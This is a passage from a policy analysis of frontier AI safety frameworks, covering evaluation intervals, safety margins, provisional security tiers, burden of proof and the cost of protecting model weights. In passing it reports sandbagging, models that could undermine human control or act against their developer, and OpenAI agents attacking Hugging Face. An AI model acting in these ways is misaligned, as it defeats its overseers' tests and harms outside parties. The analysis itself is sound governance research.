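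Anthropic dropped its 6x margin in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be. It kept the 4x interval but extended the three-month limit to six months, because the shorter limit had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Under the new rules, it had to argue that a model was far enough below the thresholds, and to forecast informally how much test results would improve before the next full round. It aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month of the 4x or six-month mark. If a model was only just below a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could limit further training to less than another 4x.

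A 4x test interval is safe only if the real safety margin is larger than 4x. From October 2024, Anthropic relied on its informal forecasts to establish that it was, so the interval was only as reliable as those forecasts.

Anthropic's 2026 policy does not set test intervals by compute. In version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic promises a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or automated research. The rule for internal models does not mention biological weapons. Neither the release rule nor the internal rule covers a partly trained copy that nobody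 is using yet. Anthropic may well test such copies, but the policy does not specify when it must.

Google has also stopped publishing figures. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google checks for a material change in capability when it completes a round of post-training, which catches gains from its own new methods more directly than waiting for a set date. It sets "alert thresholds" intended to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may test more often or move the thresholds if progress suggests the margin is no longer adequate.

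| Policy | When tests or reports are due | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute and every three months | 6x |
| Google, 2024 (aims) | Every 6x and every three months of fine-tuning progress | At least 6x or three months |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | After 4x or six months of post-training gains | No figure; informal forecasts |
| Google, version 3.1 | Before first release, with checks after post-training | No figure; alert thresholds |
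| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | No figure |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google's framework 10% for the frequency of its tests because the framework did not define the safety margin or explain what determined the schedule. The rating predates version 3.1, which also omits both details.

Anthropic made a reasonable case for more flexible rules when it abandoned predefined tests. It argued that such tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) instead argues for setting thresholds when designing a test, because disagreements do more damage once the results are in. A developer that has spent months training a model has a strong incentive to decide that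 a bad result is not so worrying.

Written figures also let outsiders check a company's conduct. Because Anthropic's policy included a three-month deadline and a 6x margin, the company could report in 2024 that it had missed the first and had not established the second. The 6x figure was probably more precise than the evidence justified. A developer could instead publish a range and explain it, which would admit the uncertainty and still give others something to check.

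### Signs that a margin has failed

Developers are unlikely to see the exact moment when a model crosses a threshold. They can look for indirect signs that the margin is smaller than they thought:

- A model's score jumps from almost zero to far above the trigger within one interval. The capability is growing too fast for that interval.
- An older copy that cleared a test triggers it when testers try better prompts, tools or fine-tuning. Other results from the same period may be too low as well.
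- The finished model scores much higher than its partly trained copies led the developer to expect.
- Training uses up the room left for testing before the results arrive. With Anthropic's original figures, this happens when effective compute grows by more than 1.5x during a test that began at 0.67T.
- Outside researchers or users get the model to do something that the developer's own testers could not.
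- The model passes nearly every test that the developer can run quickly, so the scores no longer show how close it is to the threshold. Anthropic reported this problem for biology in February 2026.

A test is meant to give a warning, so triggering it is not in itself a sign of failure. It may even show that the safety margin is too wide. Google allows itself to move an alert threshold if further analysis shows the model is still far from the critical level.

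After any of the warning signs appears, the developer has less reason to trust earlier results that placed the model safely below the threshold. This weakens the case for keeping the model at a lower tier during testing, a case that is disputed even when the margin is sound. The developer can compensate by shortening the test interval. If the real margin is 3x, testing after every doubling restores the 1.5x of room that Anthropic originally planned. But this schedule requires twice as many compute-based tests as a 4x interval, and rushed tests with weak elicitation would reduce the margin again.

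## Choosing the tier that applies until testing is finished

Model M's developer has to choose a provisional tier in week 15, five weeks before the model's first tests. The developer can assume the lower tier is enough until evidence shows otherwise, or assume the model needs the higher tier until evidence shows it doesn't.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 2023 policy

*Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic's 2023 policy did not settle whether an untested model should count as ASL-2 or ASL-3. Vaniver argued that presuming ASL-2 is more convenient, because leading laboratories can keep building larger models with roughly the security they already have, but that presuming ASL-3 is more secure. If a laboratory presumes ASL-2 and then finds that its model can spread itself across the internet or help terrorists commit a catastrophic attack,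 it may be too late to secure the weights properly, even if the laboratory stops training at once and delays release.

Vaniver also doubted the tests. A test can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have failed to bring it out. Yet the policy treated a lack of evidence for dangerous capabilities as evidence that a model lacked them. Vaniver thought such capabilities might appear suddenly and was not convinced that Anthropic was scaling up its models slowly enough to catch them.

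A commenter replied that Anthropic's policy was clearly to treat a model as ASL-2 until it triggered tests with a built-in safety margin, and then to apply the ASL-3 measures. The commenter expected laboratories that looked for early signs of a dangerous ability to see them before the ability appeared. If that is right, the lower tier is correct until the tests trigger, because the model is still below the threshold.

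Vaniver asked how likely laboratories were to see the signs in time. Vaniver agreed that safety margins help, but said that a developer's models will still pass from ASL-2 to ASL-3 at some point, and that it is safer for this to happen in a laboratory already secured for ASL-3. Vaniver also imagined researchers who think the next fourfold increase in scale has a 10% chance of producing an ASL-3 model. It was unclear whether 10% was low enough for them to proceed, or what the downsides of moving to ASL-3 security too early would be.

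According to the commenter, a laboratory could make detection almost as reliable as it liked by using more sensitive tests, so this was an engineering problem and not a flaw in the policy's basic assumption. But more sensitive tests usually give more false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 models need the higher tier. A test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the others will miss 10 dangerous models and flag 270 models in all. A more sensitive test that catches 99% but wrongly flags 60% of the others will miss only one dangerous model but flag 639 in all. The developer would then be moving most of its models to the higher tier anyway, which is close to the presumption Vaniver considered more secure.

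Even with a perfect test, the developer learns only that it should start the security upgrade. The commenter's rule is safe if the margin is wide enough for the developer to finish testing and build the stronger protections before the model crosses the threshold. Vaniver's prepared laboratory matters most when the margin is too small for that, as it would be for Model M if the true margin were 3x.

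### Four possible rules

A developer can settle the question with one of four rules, which differ in who has to prove what.

Under the rule the commenter described, a model stays in the lower tier until someone produces test evidence that it is dangerous. No such evidence exists for a model that hasn't been tested.

The opposite rule puts a model in the higher tier unless its developer shows that it is sufficiently far below the capability threshold. A missing test, a badly run test or a disputed result is then a reason to keep the model in the higher tier. A developer could probably still justify the lower tier for a model trained with far less compute than its best ones. It could hardly do so for Model M, because the developer itself forecast about a one-in-three chance that the model would need more than the lower tier.

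A developer can also give a new model the same tier as the most similar model it has already tested, and then has to show only that the two are alike. This works well for a minor update, as long as the developer compares it with a model that was tested thoroughly. If the developer compares each model only with the one before it, three successive threefold increases in effective compute may each look modest, even though together they make a 27-fold increase.

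Finally, a laboratory can keep all its frontier work in one high tier, tested or not. It then only has to establish whether each model counts as frontier work, which it can do before training starts by using a compute threshold. This would create the prepared laboratory that Vaniver wanted. But the single tier may be too low. Some versions of the forecast gave Model M an 8% or 14% chance of needing the tier above the higher one.

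The table applies each rule to Model M in the case where its predecessor is in the lower tier and the tests clearly show, in week 32, that Model M needs the higher one.

| Rule | Tier in week 15 | Higher tier in place | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower until a test triggers | Lower | Week 44 | 20 weeks |
| Higher unless shown to be lower, with the case due after testing | Lower | Week 44 | 20 weeks |
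| Higher unless shown to be lower, with the case due before training | Higher | Before training | None |
| Same as the most similar tested model | Lower | Week 44 | 20 weeks |
| One high tier for all frontier work | Higher | Before training | None |

Reversing the burden of proof makes no difference for Model M if the developer has until week 32 to make its case. It would matter if the results were unclear, because the developer would have to upgrade, whereas under the first rule it could leave the model in the lower tier indefinitely. Shortening the exposure window also requires an earlier deadline. If the developer had to make its case before training began in week 10, it would fail and would need the higher tier from the first day of training. The upgrade takes twelve weeks, so starting it in week 0 would delay training by two weeks.

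### The rules in developers' policies

Few developers state a presumption outright, but their policies imply one through their commitments for when evidence is missing. The table gives the key wording, which for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta comes from METR's December 2025 comparison. "SAG" is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that oversees its framework.

| Policy | Operative words | Rule |
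|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" | Higher unless shown to be lower |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Fixed minimum, no general presumption |
| OpenAI, version 2, High | "the SAG may conclude that the model does not have High or Critical capability" | Lower until a test triggers |
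| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | "reached or are forecasted to reach Critical capability" | Higher once forecast |
| Google, version 3.1 | "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" | Lower until an assessment finds the capability |
| Microsoft | "a robust indication of whether a model possesses a tracked capability" | Lower until an assessment finds the capability |
| Amazon | "When evaluations demonstrate that an Amazon frontier model has crossed" | Lower until a test triggers |
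| Meta | "assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" | Lower until an assessment finds the capability |

Anthropic has changed its rule twice. The first change, in October 2024, required the company to make a case for keeping a model in the lower tier. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible post-training methods. If it could not, it had to upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards and test again to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. Anthropic used this rule for Claude Opus 4.

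The change only partly answered Vaniver's objection. Doubt now favoured the higher tier, but only when a full assessment was due. A model that had reached neither the 4x nor the six-month threshold needed no further testing, so in effect it kept the tier of the last thoroughly tested model. Anthropic measured the 4x from that model rather than from the latest release, which prevented small steps from adding up unnoticed. But it did not put a number on "unlikely", so Vaniver's question about a 10% chance remained unanswered.

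Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains no promise to treat an unproven model as if it had crossed a threshold. Anthropic now recommends that all developers in the industry make a "strong argument" that their models will not make users or thieves significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would put the burden of proof on developers, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendation alone. It plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic stores every new model behind those protections, it has something close to a single high tier, but the policy does not commit Anthropic to doing so.

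For automated research, Anthropic considers the threshold met only if it determines that a model has crossed it, so the burden of proof is again on showing danger. The one exception is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development as needed. It expects to often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply.

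*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints was better, on balance, than making commitments a company would not keep. But it raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI treats a model as below its High threshold until testing indicates otherwise. Before release, it runs each model covered by its framework through automated tests with preset trigger scores. If the model scores below them, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action or ask for a deeper investigation. But this decision comes shortly before release, and OpenAI requires security controls for High models during development. To reduce the delay, it promises to start work on safeguards as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Even so, the weights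 of a model like M could stay in the lower tier for most of the twelve weeks needed to build those safeguards.

OpenAI is more cautious about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The company plans to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

For the Critical threshold, a forecast is enough to require more protection. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework also called for halting further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On August 18, 2026, while its evidence about Astra was still preliminary, OpenAI reported that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further tests had led the company to believe the model met the threshold. OpenAI had therefore been tightening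 its safeguards for at least two weeks before it settled the classification.

OpenAI has since moved closer to a single standard for all frontier training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was introducing security safeguards earlier in development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained in November that the company now trained frontier models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model moved on to internal use or release. The ban on internet access applies regardless of a model's test scores. OpenAI adopted these measures to contain its models, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Cutting the training computers off from the internet also blocks one way to steal a model, but it would not stop a bribed employee with physical access.

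OpenAI wants other leading developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Vaniver similarly asked for a laboratory to be ready before it crosses a threshold. However, the first criterion in OpenAI's proposal is how well a developer can monitor its model's behaviour, which is separate from protecting the weights.

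Google allows further development of a model if its assessment indicates that the model has not reached any of Google's capability levels. After an alert, Google analyses how close the model is to the critical level and then decides how to respond, so an alert does not automatically raise the tier.

Google also builds a burden of proof into some of its definitions. A model is at the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness if Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards, so doubt is enough. But a model reaches the first critical level for AI research only when it "has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. A new model hasn't been used for anything yet, so it cannot meet that definition, however capable it is. Unless Google strengthens security before the model reaches that level, as its framework permits,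 the higher tier will apply only after the acceleration has begun.

Microsoft rates a capability as low, medium, high or critical after a deeper assessment and uses the rating to choose protections. The passage that METR quotes does not cover which protections apply until that assessment is finished. In Microsoft's scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the low rating includes models that do not respond to questions about such attacks. That may be a reasonable test for release, but a thief can remove refusals, so assessors need to choose the security tier by testing a version of the model that does not refuse.

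The other policies that METR quotes differ in how much evidence they require. Amazon requires strong evidence, since it will act when tests "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. The Emirati company G42 requires less, calling for strict measures when a model's capabilities "could facilitate" a biological or cybersecurity threat. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to less than either Amazon or G42.

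### Security before release under the EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice accept security duties that do not depend on a test result. They agree to protect a model adequately throughout its life, until they publish the weights or delete them securely. Each company sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. In setting this goal, the company must consider both what its models can do now and what it expects them to do, so it cannot ignore a forecast merely because testing has not started.

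The Code lists measures for protecting weights that a company has not released. The company keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and sets up alerts to detect anyone copying them to a device it does not manage. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it may phase measures in as the model becomes more capable. The security commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

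The Code combines a minimum for all frontier work with extra protection based on the developer's expectations. For Model M, the minimum applies before the first tests, because the underlying legal duty begins when training passes the EU compute threshold. But the Code does not require the higher tier for an untested model, and the developer chooses which attackers to guard against beyond the required ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the Code. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

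### Precedents in biosafety and government secrecy

Biologists often have to handle a sample before they know what is in it. The main American guidance is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. Under this guidance, if an agent is closely related, judging by the immune response it provokes, to one that requires Biosafety Level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level, laboratories handle it at that level until they have enough data to confirm or change the classification. BSL-2 is appropriate for human blood and tissue that might contain an unknown infection. The starting level depends on what the sample most resembles or where it came from. It can be stricter when there is nothing to compare the sample with. Vaniver notes that extraterrestrial samples are BSL-4 by default, to a standard stricter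 than any existing BSL-4 laboratory could meet.

This approach works less well for AI because developers build each new model to be more capable than the last. A frontier model's nearest tested relative will therefore usually be weaker, and copying its tier tends to give too little protection. Biologists can also send a dangerous sample to an existing BSL-4 laboratory, whereas an AI developer may have no higher-tier facility ready. Biosafety levels exist mainly to prevent accidental infection and escape, while security tiers have to prevent deliberate theft of the weights. A commenter on Vaniver's post who had worked in BSL-3 laboratories thought the comparison was a good one, and was more concerned that Anthropic's commitments were voluntary.

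American presidents have given opposite instructions for classifying information when officials are in doubt. Under Executive Order 12356, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1982, officials with reasonable doubt about whether information needed classifying had to protect it as if it were classified. If they doubted which level it needed, they had to use the higher one. In both cases, an authorised official had to decide within 30 days. Under Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama issued in 2009, officials with significant doubt leave the information unclassified or choose the lower level. However, employees or contractors without authority to classify must still protect information they produce and believe should be secret while the responsible agency decides, which it must do within 30 days. A government can therefore protect information more strictly while it decides, even if its rule for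 the final decision is to choose the lower level when in doubt.

An AI developer could also set a high provisional tier and a deadline for the final decision. But whether to choose the lower level when in doubt depends on who decides. Officials may classify too much because secrecy shields them from blame and has few downsides for them, and favoring the lower level corrects for that. A developer has the opposite incentive, since a higher tier slows its own research, so the same reasoning supports favoring the higher tier for AI. Secrecy also keeps information from the public, whereas a developer can protect a model's weights heavily and still sell access to the model. And a developer can't learn what Model M can do by reading its weights, the way an official can read a document before deciding how to classify it.

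## Comparing the cost of a tier set too low with one set too high

A developer that chooses the higher tier whenever it is in doubt will sometimes pay for security that a model did not need, while one that chooses the lower tier will sometimes leave a dangerous model poorly protected. Which policy is better depends on how likely each mistake is and how serious its consequences are.

### Who bears each mistake

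When the tier is too low, a thief is more likely to get a dangerous model, and most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision. If someone used the stolen model to start an epidemic, no company could compensate the victims. The developer loses too. RAND warns that a leak of research know-how could wipe out an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build. Stolen weights could do similar damage.

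When the tier is too high, the developer pays for extra staff, its research slows and it releases the model later. This also affects the public, because customers wait longer for a useful model. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that the public could be harmed in another way. If the company slowed down to add protections while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing models, though it could still be true.

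An unnecessarily expensive tier can also weaken the framework that requires it. Anthropic's old policy attached very costly measures, or even a pause, to the higher thresholds. GovAI reports that Anthropic concluded this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's personal account of the 2026 rewrite he led, adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A company may therefore remove a tier it can't afford from its policy before the tier has protected anything.

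A developer can lower a security tier that was set too high, but it can't recall weights stolen because the tier was set too low. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, and explained in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

### What stricter security costs

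No developer appears to have published how much a security tier costs or how much research time is lost to it. Anthropic has released the most useful figures, which cover staffing. In version 2.2 of its policy, it expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. When it activated the standard in May 2025, it reported that 5.2% of employees worked in security or closely related roles. That figure includes people the company would have employed under ASL-2, so ASL-3 added a smaller share.

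The upgrade was part of a set of more than 100 new controls. Some require extra reviews and cryptographic signatures for changes to sensitive code. Anthropic said these did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helps to review routine changes. It gave no measurements, and the statement does not cover the other controls, such as the rule that a second person must approve each employee's request for access to the weights. The company was also still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Engineers often ask for exceptions when a control gets in the way of their work, so reducing them may have slowed engineers later.

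Some controls have benefits beyond the protection they were meant to give. Anthropic limited how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and to do this it had to find out how data was already leaving. It says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

Costs probably rise steeply at the higher tiers. Google warns that SL4 may have "substantial innovation costs", though it does not estimate them. Anthropic has said it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. How much such measures slow research depends on their design. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests building interfaces that let researchers do their normal work without direct access to the weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, argue that data-centre security standards for frontier AI must be designed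 with productivity in mind.

Some people believe that no security tier can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that a tier strict enough to do so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage half-jokingly calls them "security doomers". He finds their view reasonable, because an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once, and because states will spend heavily. The Stuxnet cyberattack, for example, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. But he thinks the effort is sometimes worthwhile, particularly for protecting model weights.

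Nobody has published a total cost for the higher tier, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose Model M's developer has 2,000 employees who cost $500,000 each per year. The higher tier requires 40 more security staff, at $20 million a year. It slows everyone's work by 1%, which wastes about $10 million. It also delays training by two weeks, during which chips costing $10 million a week sit idle. The total for the first year is $50 million. If the slowdown were 10%, the total would be $140 million. The slowdown is therefore what the developer most needs to measure, but Anthropic has offered only a general assurance about it, covering one group of controls.

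### Is a 10% chance low enough?

A developer can answer Vaniver's question about a 10% chance by comparing the expected benefit of stricter security with its cost. It should apply the higher tier when

p × d × L > C,

where p is the chance that the model needs the higher tier, d is the fall in the probability of theft, L is the loss if someone steals a model that needs the higher tier, and C is the added cost. The developer gets p from its forecasts.

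As an illustration, let p be 10% and C be $50 million, and suppose the higher tier cuts the probability of theft over the year from 2% to 0.5%, so that d is 0.015. The higher tier then has a 0.15% chance (0.10 × 0.015) of preventing the theft of a dangerous model. Dividing $50 million by 0.0015 gives a break-even loss of about $33 billion. The developer should upgrade first if theft would cause more damage than that on average, and can otherwise proceed under the lower tier. If p were 1%, the break-even loss would be about $333 billion.

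The table shows the break-even loss for other values, with d held at 0.015. The last row uses the earlier forecast that Model M had a 35% chance of needing more than the lower tier.

| Chance of needing the higher tier | Added cost $10 million | Added cost $50 million | Added cost $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $67 billion | $333 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| 10% | $6.7 billion | $33 billion | $333 billion |
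| 35% | $1.9 billion | $9.5 billion | $95 billion |

A developer that counted only its own losses would reach a different answer. Suppose the theft of Model M would cost the company $1 billion in lost advantage, whether or not the model was dangerous. The higher tier would save it an average of $15 million (0.015 × $1 billion), less than the $50 million cost, so the company would stay in the lower tier however large p was. If it also counted the public's losses, it would upgrade when p was 10% and the expected public loss exceeded about $23 billion.

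### How far to trust the calculation

L is the least certain input. Even with a dangerous model, most thieves might never cause a catastrophe. Nobody can estimate the chance of one to within two percentage points, and a difference that small can move L across break-even. If a stolen model had a 10% chance of leading to $300 billion in damage, L would be $30 billion, just below break-even for the 10% case. With a 12% chance, L would be $36 billion, just above that break-even point.

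The developer also has to use the average loss, which can be far from the most likely one. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance of a $1 billion loss and a 10% chance of a $500 billion loss. The average is about $51 billion, so the developer should upgrade, even though the loss would probably be much too small to justify it. A developer that plans around the most likely outcome will systematically choose too little security.

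Companies' published policies do not give the missing values. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how well they defined how much risk they would accept, and none reached 25%. The policies often define thresholds with words such as "severe" and "acceptable", without measurable conditions. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company that stays in the lower tier expects a small loss, thinks a large loss is very unlikely, or has not done the calculation.

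#### Security that serves the next model

The calculation assigns the whole cost to Model M, but a developer can use the same protections for later models. A developer that will soon need the higher tier anyway will have to go through a disruptive upgrade at some point, so the $20 million delay is not a cost of acting early. The remaining cost is $30 million a year for staff and slower work. In the 10% case, excluding the delay lowers the break-even loss from $33 billion to $20 billion. The protections also cover every other model in the same facility, so p becomes the chance that at least one model there needs the higher tier.

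Anthropic built its ASL-3 protections early partly because it expected to improve them through use. The argument for building early is weaker when the next threshold is far away. Three years of unnecessary staff and slower research would cost $90 million. Security built for one tier may also be of limited use for the next. For example, ASL-3 was not meant to stop the states that a higher tier would have to keep out.

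#### Buying a test first

A developer can also pay for better information before paying for security. The previous section described a test that catches 90% of the models that need the higher tier and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If p is 10%, the test flags 27% of models. The chance that a model needs the higher tier is then about 33% if it is flagged and about 1.4% if it is not.

Suppose L is $50 billion. Without the test, the developer should upgrade, at a cost of $50 million. If it tests first and upgrades only flagged models, it spends an average of $13.5 million on upgrades. One in every 100 models it tests is dangerous but not flagged, which adds an expected loss of $7.5 million. The total is $21 million, so the developer should be willing to pay up to $29 million for the test.

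This assumes that the results arrive before the developer has to choose a tier, but Model M's results arrive long after. The developer can get earlier evidence by retesting Model M's predecessor with better elicitation. It can also start the slowest parts of the upgrade while it waits, and if the model turns out to be harmless, it loses only what it spent on those parts.

#### Rivals that do not follow

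Stealing Model M adds little harm if the thief can easily get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. If there is an 80% chance of that, only a fifth of the loss depends on Model M's security, and the break-even loss for the 10% case rises from $33 billion to $167 billion. Google similarly thinks its own recommendations will have limited social value unless all frontier developers follow them.

But every developer can make the same argument about the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry. Anthropic tried to prevent this in its 2023 policy, which allowed the company to lower a model's tier if defences improved, but not because a competitor's model was just as dangerous.

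The argument also fails for the leading developer, because a thief can't find an equally capable model elsewhere. Rivals may catch up within months, which would reduce the benefit of protecting the model. The leading developer therefore has the strongest reason to apply the higher tier early, when it knows least about what its model can do.

### Google's case for moderate security

Google DeepMind (2025) presented its tiers as a way to balance reducing risk against allowing access and innovation. It has explained more fully than other developers why it recommends only moderate security for some dangerous capabilities, and its arguments correspond to the terms of the calculation.

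In version 2 of its framework, from February 2025, Google set two thresholds for cyberattack. A model reached one if it could drastically cut the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations, and the other if it could cut the cost of high-impact attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, by a factor of ten or more. Google recommended only SL2 for both.

Google pointed out that individuals with limited expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations. A stolen model would let them do so cheaply and on a large scale, but defences might improve as models reached this level. Google expected better defences to reduce the harm from high-impact attacks too. It called the net cost of theft "relatively ambiguous" in both cases, and concluded that this counted against security that would slow innovation more. In other words, Google was confident that C was large but unsure about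 L.

By April 2026, Google had replaced the two thresholds with one and raised its recommendation to SL2+, but it still argued against anything stricter for much the same reasons. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, welcomed the move to SL2+.

The table sets out Google's current reasons for not going further, with the part of the calculation that each one makes smaller.

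| Ability | Google's reason for not recommending more | Input it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to make biological and similar weapons | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal the model | d |
| Cyberattack | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm | L |
| Harmful manipulation | Harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself | L |
| Substantially accelerating AI research | The gains come from models combined with workflows, so the weights alone are worth less | L |
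| Fully automating AI research | None: Google recommends SL4 despite the cost | None |

These arguments are a useful reminder that a more capable model does not always need the strictest security available. If defenders can use a new ability as effectively as attackers, a theft may do little lasting damage, and money spent on security could do more good elsewhere. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests using AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure quickly. Spending on this would lower L for every stolen model, including other companies' models.

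For cyberattacks, however, the argument depends on timing. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, while defenders have to find each weakness, write a fix and get it installed. If the model is unreleased, most defenders don't have access to it. SL2+ also isn't designed to stop well-resourced states, which might want such a model, so a stricter tier could reduce the probability of theft considerably.

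The argument about weapons has a different gap. Someone with few resources may be unable to steal a model, but a more capable thief could sell it to them or publish it. Extra protection that stops the capable thief would therefore also prevent harm by people who could never have broken in themselves. Google acknowledges that a leak of such a model's weights could be highly damaging because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic similarly saw no clear reason to expect better defences to offset the danger from biological and similar weapons, but it left open whether cyber capabilities would need stricter protection, partly because defenders might use them too.

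Google's judgement would be easier to check if the company estimated the "costs to innovation" it wants to avoid. As the developer, Google bears much of those costs directly but only a small part of the loss from a theft.

### Middle courses

A developer can adopt a tier's protections at different times. The simplest compromise is to strengthen the security of the weights immediately and add the stricter deployment safeguards after testing. Someone could steal the weights before release, but filters and account checks only help once the model has users.

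Leaving the deployment safeguards until later also avoids counting their cost too early. Anthropic's ASL-3 filters add what it calls a moderate amount of computation and sometimes block legitimate requests, but only once people are using the model. Suppose such safeguards would add $30 million to the $50 million cost of security. If the developer treated the two as one package, the break-even loss for the 10% case would rise from $33 billion to $53 billion, although the safeguards would do nothing to prevent theft. The developer might then reject security that was worth buying separately.

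Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to apply security and deployment standards separately. It required ASL-3 security, but not the ASL-3 deployment standard, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If one of Anthropic's models needed ASL-3, the company could keep training others of equal or greater ability once it met the security standard, even if it had not met the deployment standard.

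The compromise is less suitable for a model that could do harm inside the company. Google requires safeguards for high-risk internal use once a model reaches its thresholds for AI research, because the danger includes the model acting against its developer's intentions, which protecting the weights from theft would not prevent.

A developer can also protect one model more strictly than the rest of its laboratory. Anthropic's policy gave the example of storing the weights in a dedicated, isolated network. The network still had to meet the ASL-3 standard, so the saving came from securing a smaller space. If the network cost $10 million and protected Model M as well as the full upgrade would, the break-even loss at a 10% chance would be only $6.7 billion. But researchers would have to work on the model only inside the network, and any copy left outside would defeat its purpose.

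Google's Tracked Capability Levels do little to protect model weights, because Google attaches no recommended security level to them. They apply before a model reaches a critical level, and the commentary on version 3.1 praises them for starting risk management earlier. However, Google DeepMind (2025) states that it applies some security measures before that point as part of normal development.

Finally, a developer can buy the most effective controls first. Suppose that $10 million of the $50 million would cut the probability of theft from 2% to 1%, and the other $40 million would cut it from 1% to 0.5%. At a 10% chance of needing the higher tier, the first $10 million is worth spending if L exceeds $10 billion, but the other $40 million is worth spending only if L exceeds $80 billion. If L were $40 billion, the whole tier would pass the test because it would prevent $60 million in expected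 losses for $50 million. But the last $40 million would prevent only $20 million of those losses, so the developer would do better to stop after the first $10 million.

Developers can't easily tell how much each control reduces the probability of theft. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights may stop a thief who has taken over one employee's account, but not one who breaks into the server that stores the weights. If thieves can easily switch to another method, a few cheap controls may barely reduce the probability of theft until the developer has blocked the other methods too.

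## Deciding when tests cannot exclude the higher tier

Suppose that Model M's tests in week 32 give mixed results instead of the clear answer in the example so far. Model M beats its predecessor on most of the biology tests, and some of its answers worry the outside experts, but nobody has shown that it could guide a novice all the way to a weapon. The developer has to decide whether these results rule out the dangerous ability. If they don't, the developer must choose how to protect a model that may turn out to be harmless.

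### Why absence is harder to show than presence

As Vaniver objected, a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because better prompts, more tools or more attempts might have revealed the ability. This is harder when a model could contribute to a catastrophe in many ways. Testers need to find only one to show the model is dangerous, but they have to check every serious one to show it is safe.

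Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a compelling case that the company had mapped the most likely and most harmful threats and tested for every substantial one. In practice, coverage was uneven. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it ran its own tests for biological weapons but relied on British and American government institutes to analyze chemical ones. The US National Nuclear Security Administration did the nuclear and radiological testing and shared only high-level results with the company.

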